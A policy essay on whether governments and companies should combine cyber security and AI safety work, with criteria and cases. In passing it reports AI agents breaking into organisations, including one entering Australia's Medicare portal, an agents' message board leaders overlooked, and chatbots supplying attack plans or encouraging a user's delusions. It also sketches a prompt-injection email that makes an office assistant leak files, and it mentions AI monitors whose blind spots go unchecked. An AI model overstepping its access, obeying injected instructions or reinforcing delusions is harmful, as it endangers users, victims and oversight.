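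Of the three governments, this one comes closest to having separate bodies with a joint team. But the arrangement is at an early stage, and the two bodies still have to settle how a joint response would work. For example, they need to decide who would take charge if an AI agent were moving through a hospital's network at night.

### The European Union

The European Commission's AI Office supervises developers of general-purpose AI models. ENISA supports governments and receives reports of exploited flaws in digital products. National authorities do most of the enforcement in both fields.

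The division of responsibility follows the EU's laws, so a company that sells hiring software may answer to one authority for the security of its product and another for the accuracy of its scores. Letting the same evidence count under both laws reduces paperwork for companies, but it is less useful during an incident, when investigators need to examine a runaway agent together.

### Arguments for combining the work

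Few people understand both computer networks and AI models, and dividing them between agencies can leave each agency with too few. Keeping one specialist on duty at all 168 hours of the week takes five people working 35 hours each, even before holidays. If a government divides 12 such specialists equally between three agencies, each gets four, which is too few to keep one on duty around the clock. Working together, the 12 can fill two such posts.

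The US government is short of experts in AI and cyber security. Johnson reports that Senators Maria Cantwell and Mike Rounds want CAISSI to hire more people who know AI, cyber security and model testing. CISA has lost more than a thousand employees, including key experts in AI security, according to Cybersecurity Dive.

A joint team can pool the same 12 people without a merger, though joint teams are fragile. An agency that is short of staff can call its people back, and the specialists' own managers may not reward work done for the joint team.

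**One contact for victims.** OpenAI learned in August 2026 that its agent had entered Australia's Medicare portal. According to the Australian prime minister, it did not tell him until 10 September, when it emailed its findings to a general government inbox, Johnson reports. A published contact for AI incidents would have made clear where to send them. In the US, an industry source told Axios that the cuts at CISA had also made it harder for companies to know who to share threat intelligence with.

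Two separate agencies can share one contact address if the staff who read the messages know where to send each case. If the staff misjudge a report, the agency that needs it may never see it, so they should send doubtful cases to both.

**Trust with infrastructure operators.** A cyber security agency already knows people at banks, hospitals and water companies. These relationships are becoming more important as AI finds flaws faster. *Lawmakers call on White House to develop defensive AI cyber systems* (Greig and Smalley, 2026) reports that Clayton blamed patching for a series of outages in November 2026 at banks, technology companies and airlines. Organisations were installing many more patches than usual, and some systems did not restart properly. An agency in touch with both AI developers and operators could advise which patches are urgent and which can wait for more testing.

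Cantwell and Rounds want CISA to lead the effort to get AI defences to banks, hospitals, utilities and government agencies. In their letter, they ask the task force to bring CISA and NIST together with AI developers, security companies and operators, so they are proposing cooperation rather than a merger.

Staff losses weaken this argument, because trust depends on people. McKay (2026) reports in *Who's Going to Protect America's Infrastructure After Trump Gutted CISA?* that CISA has lost about a third of its workforce and reduced its help to operators. Even so, CISA would only have to repair relationships that a new AI agency would have to build from nothing.

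### Arguments against combining the work

A cyber security agency looks for intruders, so it may neglect harms that involve no attacker, such as those a system causes while working normally. The White House task force's three areas of risk do not obviously include mental health, discrimination or the loss of jobs. The UK's institute moved away from work on bias when it changed its name.

The terms used in policy can hide the same gap. *Contesting the AI-Cybersecurity Nexus* (Muller, 2025) describes confusion in British policy between "AI safety", which there means protection against misuse, and "AI security", which means defending systems against new threats. Neither definition covers a chatbot that harms someone by accident.

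People who favour a merger can reply that a law could require the merged body to deal with such harms and reserve money for that work. Another option is to leave the harms to other regulators, which is in effect what Senator Markey has chosen. His proposed board would investigate hacks, while a separate agenda from his office covers workers, children's safety and AI bias. Leaving the harms to other regulators works only if those regulators have the money and technical knowledge to deal with them.

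Cyber security and AI security can require different expertise. Greig and Smalley report that in a test by investigators at the US Government Accountability Office, ChatGPT, Claude, Gemini and Grok all provided plans for terrorist attacks. The investigators didn't have to break into a computer to get them. A network specialist could confirm that all four services were secure and still not know whether the plans would work.

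One agency can employ several kinds of expert, but deciding whose work comes first is harder. A director who spent 20 years tracing intruders will probably find it easier to judge a request for network sensors than a request to hire psychologists.

Merging responsibility for cyber security and AI security would give CISA more to do when it is already struggling. The White House has proposed cutting another $700 million from CISA's budget, according to the Brennan Center, and the agency has had no Senate-confirmed leader during Trump's second term. But its acting director, Nick Andersen, has insisted that it is ready to play a leading role in AI security.

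CISA is hiring again, with about 400 candidates in recruitment or security checks and plans to hire at least 600 more, Sabin reports. They would roughly replace the thousand or so people who left, though not their experience. A merger might reduce some duplicated work later, but for the first year or two the reorganisation would take up the time of managers who are supposed to be dealing with incidents.

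Separate bodies can be overloaded too. A bill from the House Science Committee (2026) would allow a study of whether to make CAISSI a separate agency. That change might give CAISSI more money and authority, but it would also give the US one more agency to coordinate.

*Cybersecurity Will Swallow Digital Policy in the AI Age* (Komaitis, 2026) argues that governments have long used security to justify controlling data, platforms and networks, often by overstating the danger. AI has now made the danger real, but Komaitis denies that this justifies central control. Attacks cross borders, and attackers can use a weakly protected computer in one country to attack others, so security depends on shared standards, open research and cooperation between countries. If governments instead restrict access to defensive AI, the countries they exclude become easier targets.

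Komaitis mainly criticises state control, and the proposed remedies would bring cyber security and AI specialists closer together. The argument is a reason to oppose a merged body only if that body gains powers to restrict AI, or if its work becomes so secret that outsiders can't take part. Both are plausible when an intelligence agency is in charge.

Muller, who writes for the Peace Research Institute Oslo, is at least as worried about companies. After ChatGPT appeared, British officials hurried to fit AI into existing cyber security policy and relied on ideas from the firms that sell AI. Muller fears that technical experts and industry will make decisions that should be open to democratic debate. A separate AI body would not necessarily avoid this problem, because it would also need the companies' cooperation to test their models.

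*AI and Cyber*, a 2025 commentary by Tom Johansmeyer for the British defence research institute RUSI, raises another objection, that treating AI as a security threat too early draws attention and money away from problems that are already hurting people. Johansmeyer compares the AI threat with "cyberwar", which two analysts announced in 1993 and which has repeatedly fallen short of predictions. The heavy use of words such as "could" and "may" is a warning sign in both cases.

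AI agents broke into real organisations in 2026, which weakens that comparison. The point about attention still has some force. NCSC's *Cyber chief* (2026) warns of AI-powered attacks on Britain's critical infrastructure within two years, which is still a forecast. But much of what the NCSC recommends in response, such as replacing neglected technology, would be worth doing even if the forecast were wrong.

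A practical way to limit state control is to separate the power to give orders from the work of helping victims. CISA is part of the Department of Homeland Security, which could shut down a company's models under the AI Kill Switch Act. A company might then hesitate to tell CISA about a near miss. Markey's proposed board would reduce this problem because it would not assign fault. Pilots are similarly more willing to report mistakes to people who can't punish them.

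### Five criteria and three cases

These arguments suggest five criteria: skills, speed, information flow, independence and coverage of other harms. They lead to different answers for different kinds of problem.

| Criterion | Stolen weights | A prompt-injection flaw | A chatbot that harms a user's mental health |
|---|---|---|---|
| Skills: who understands the problem? | People who trace intruders, and people who know what the model can do | People who know how models fail, and people who know what the software permits | Psychologists and doctors, and people who test models |
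| Speed: how soon must someone act? | Within hours | Before attackers find the flaw | At once for a user in danger, over months for the product |
| Information flow: who else needs to know? | Other laboratories, and likely victims of the stolen model | Companies with similar assistants | Regulators, health services and other chatbot makers |
| Independence: who may want to play it down? | The laboratory, if its security was poor | The supplier, if it denies that this is a flaw | The company, if long conversations earn it money |
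| Coverage: what might a cyber security agency miss? | What a thief could do with the model | How the model can be misled | Nearly everything |

If an intruder is copying the weights of a laboratory's most capable model, the first job is to find the intruder and cut the connection, which is ordinary cyber security work. At 100 megabytes a second, copying one terabyte of weights would take less than three hours.

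Once a model's weights have been stolen, nobody can get them back, and the important question is what the thief can do with them. CAISI may have tested the model and know, for example, how well it writes exploits, so it could tell CISA which organisations to warn first. The cyber security agency should therefore lead the response, with AI specialists joining on the first day.

One US bill would instead give developers of models that meet a risk threshold seven days to report stolen weights to the Commerce Department, according to Capitol Releases. That is far too slow to stop a thief, though it may be fast enough to plan against later misuse. Commerce would also have to pass the report to the agencies that trace intruders. Having developers report to Commerce and those agencies at the same time would be quicker.

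Independence matters later, when someone has to judge whether the laboratory protected the weights properly. The agency that helped with the response is not ideally placed to do this, because it depends on the laboratory's goodwill. Cybersecurity Dive reports that a House bill would have the Government Accountability Office audit how developers protect their weights, which would keep that judgement separate from the response.

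Suppose a researcher finds a prompt-injection flaw that lets an email make an AI office assistant leak files. The assessor has to understand both why the model obeyed the email and how the files got out. If cyber security and AI security are handled by separate bodies, the cyber security agency might see only odd behaviour by a model, while the AI body might see a badly configured product. Each could reasonably send the researcher to the other.

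A joint team is the best fit. It could use the existing CVE process and warn other companies whose assistants read email and send messages. *H.R. 9333*, a US bill, would be a step towards this. According to Quiver Quantitative's summary, NIST would work with CISA to create a voluntary system for reporting AI flaws.

The bill defines a flaw broadly enough to include accidents and other undesirable effects, even without malicious intent. That would prevent reports from going unhandled because neither of two agencies is responsible for them, but it could also create a backlog. The team would need to separate leaks that attackers can use today from complaints about rude answers, and refer the complaints elsewhere.

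Sharing information about such flaws has been slow to organise. The White House ordered a centre for sharing information about AI security in 2025. In February 2026, Andersen said it was the subject of an "ongoing policy dialogue" and had no completion date, according to Nextgov/FCW's *AI info-sharing center is in development, CISA official says* (2026). An existing team with a few borrowed specialists could probably start sooner than a new centre.

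Suppose a lonely user talks for several hours a day to a chatbot that encourages their belief that the neighbours are spies. Nobody has attacked the chatbot, and its login system, servers and logs all work properly, so a cyber security agency would have nothing to investigate.

This case needs a separate body with access to medical advice and the power to demand records from the company. In the US, the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which protects consumers, is a better candidate than CISA. In September 2025, the FTC ordered seven companies to provide information about how their companion chatbots affect children and teenagers. An AI testing body could help by measuring how often a model reinforces false beliefs. The UK institute's research on persuasion would be relevant, although the institute is not a regulator.

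The cyber security agency still has a small role, because investigators may not know at first whether the model behaved this way on its own or someone changed its standing instructions. They should be able to ask a security specialist to check, and take back the case if there was no intruder.

### Security and safety teams in a company

A company can choose between the same arrangements. The firm with the travel assistant rents its model and has few staff, so one security team is enough if someone on it understands AI. Someone else should still be responsible for complaints about harmful or wrong answers, since the security team has little reason to look at them.

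A laboratory that trains its own models will usually do better with separate security and safety teams and a joint team to handle incidents. The security team protects the weights and the network, while the safety team studies what the models do without being instructed to. Managers whose bonuses depend on releasing a model on time should not be able to overrule the safety team's findings on their own.

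Some jobs can go undone because each team assumes the other is responsible. According to Johnson, Painter told Congress that AI systems now do much of the monitoring of other AI systems. The security team may see such a monitor as a model for the safety team to test, while the safety team sees it as a security tool. One named person should be responsible for finding out what the monitor misses.

Information also has to reach people who can act on it. At OpenAI, one team saw the agents' message board weeks before the leaders responsible for incident response understood its significance. A joint team should therefore always have someone on duty who knows both fields and has the authority to stop a test.
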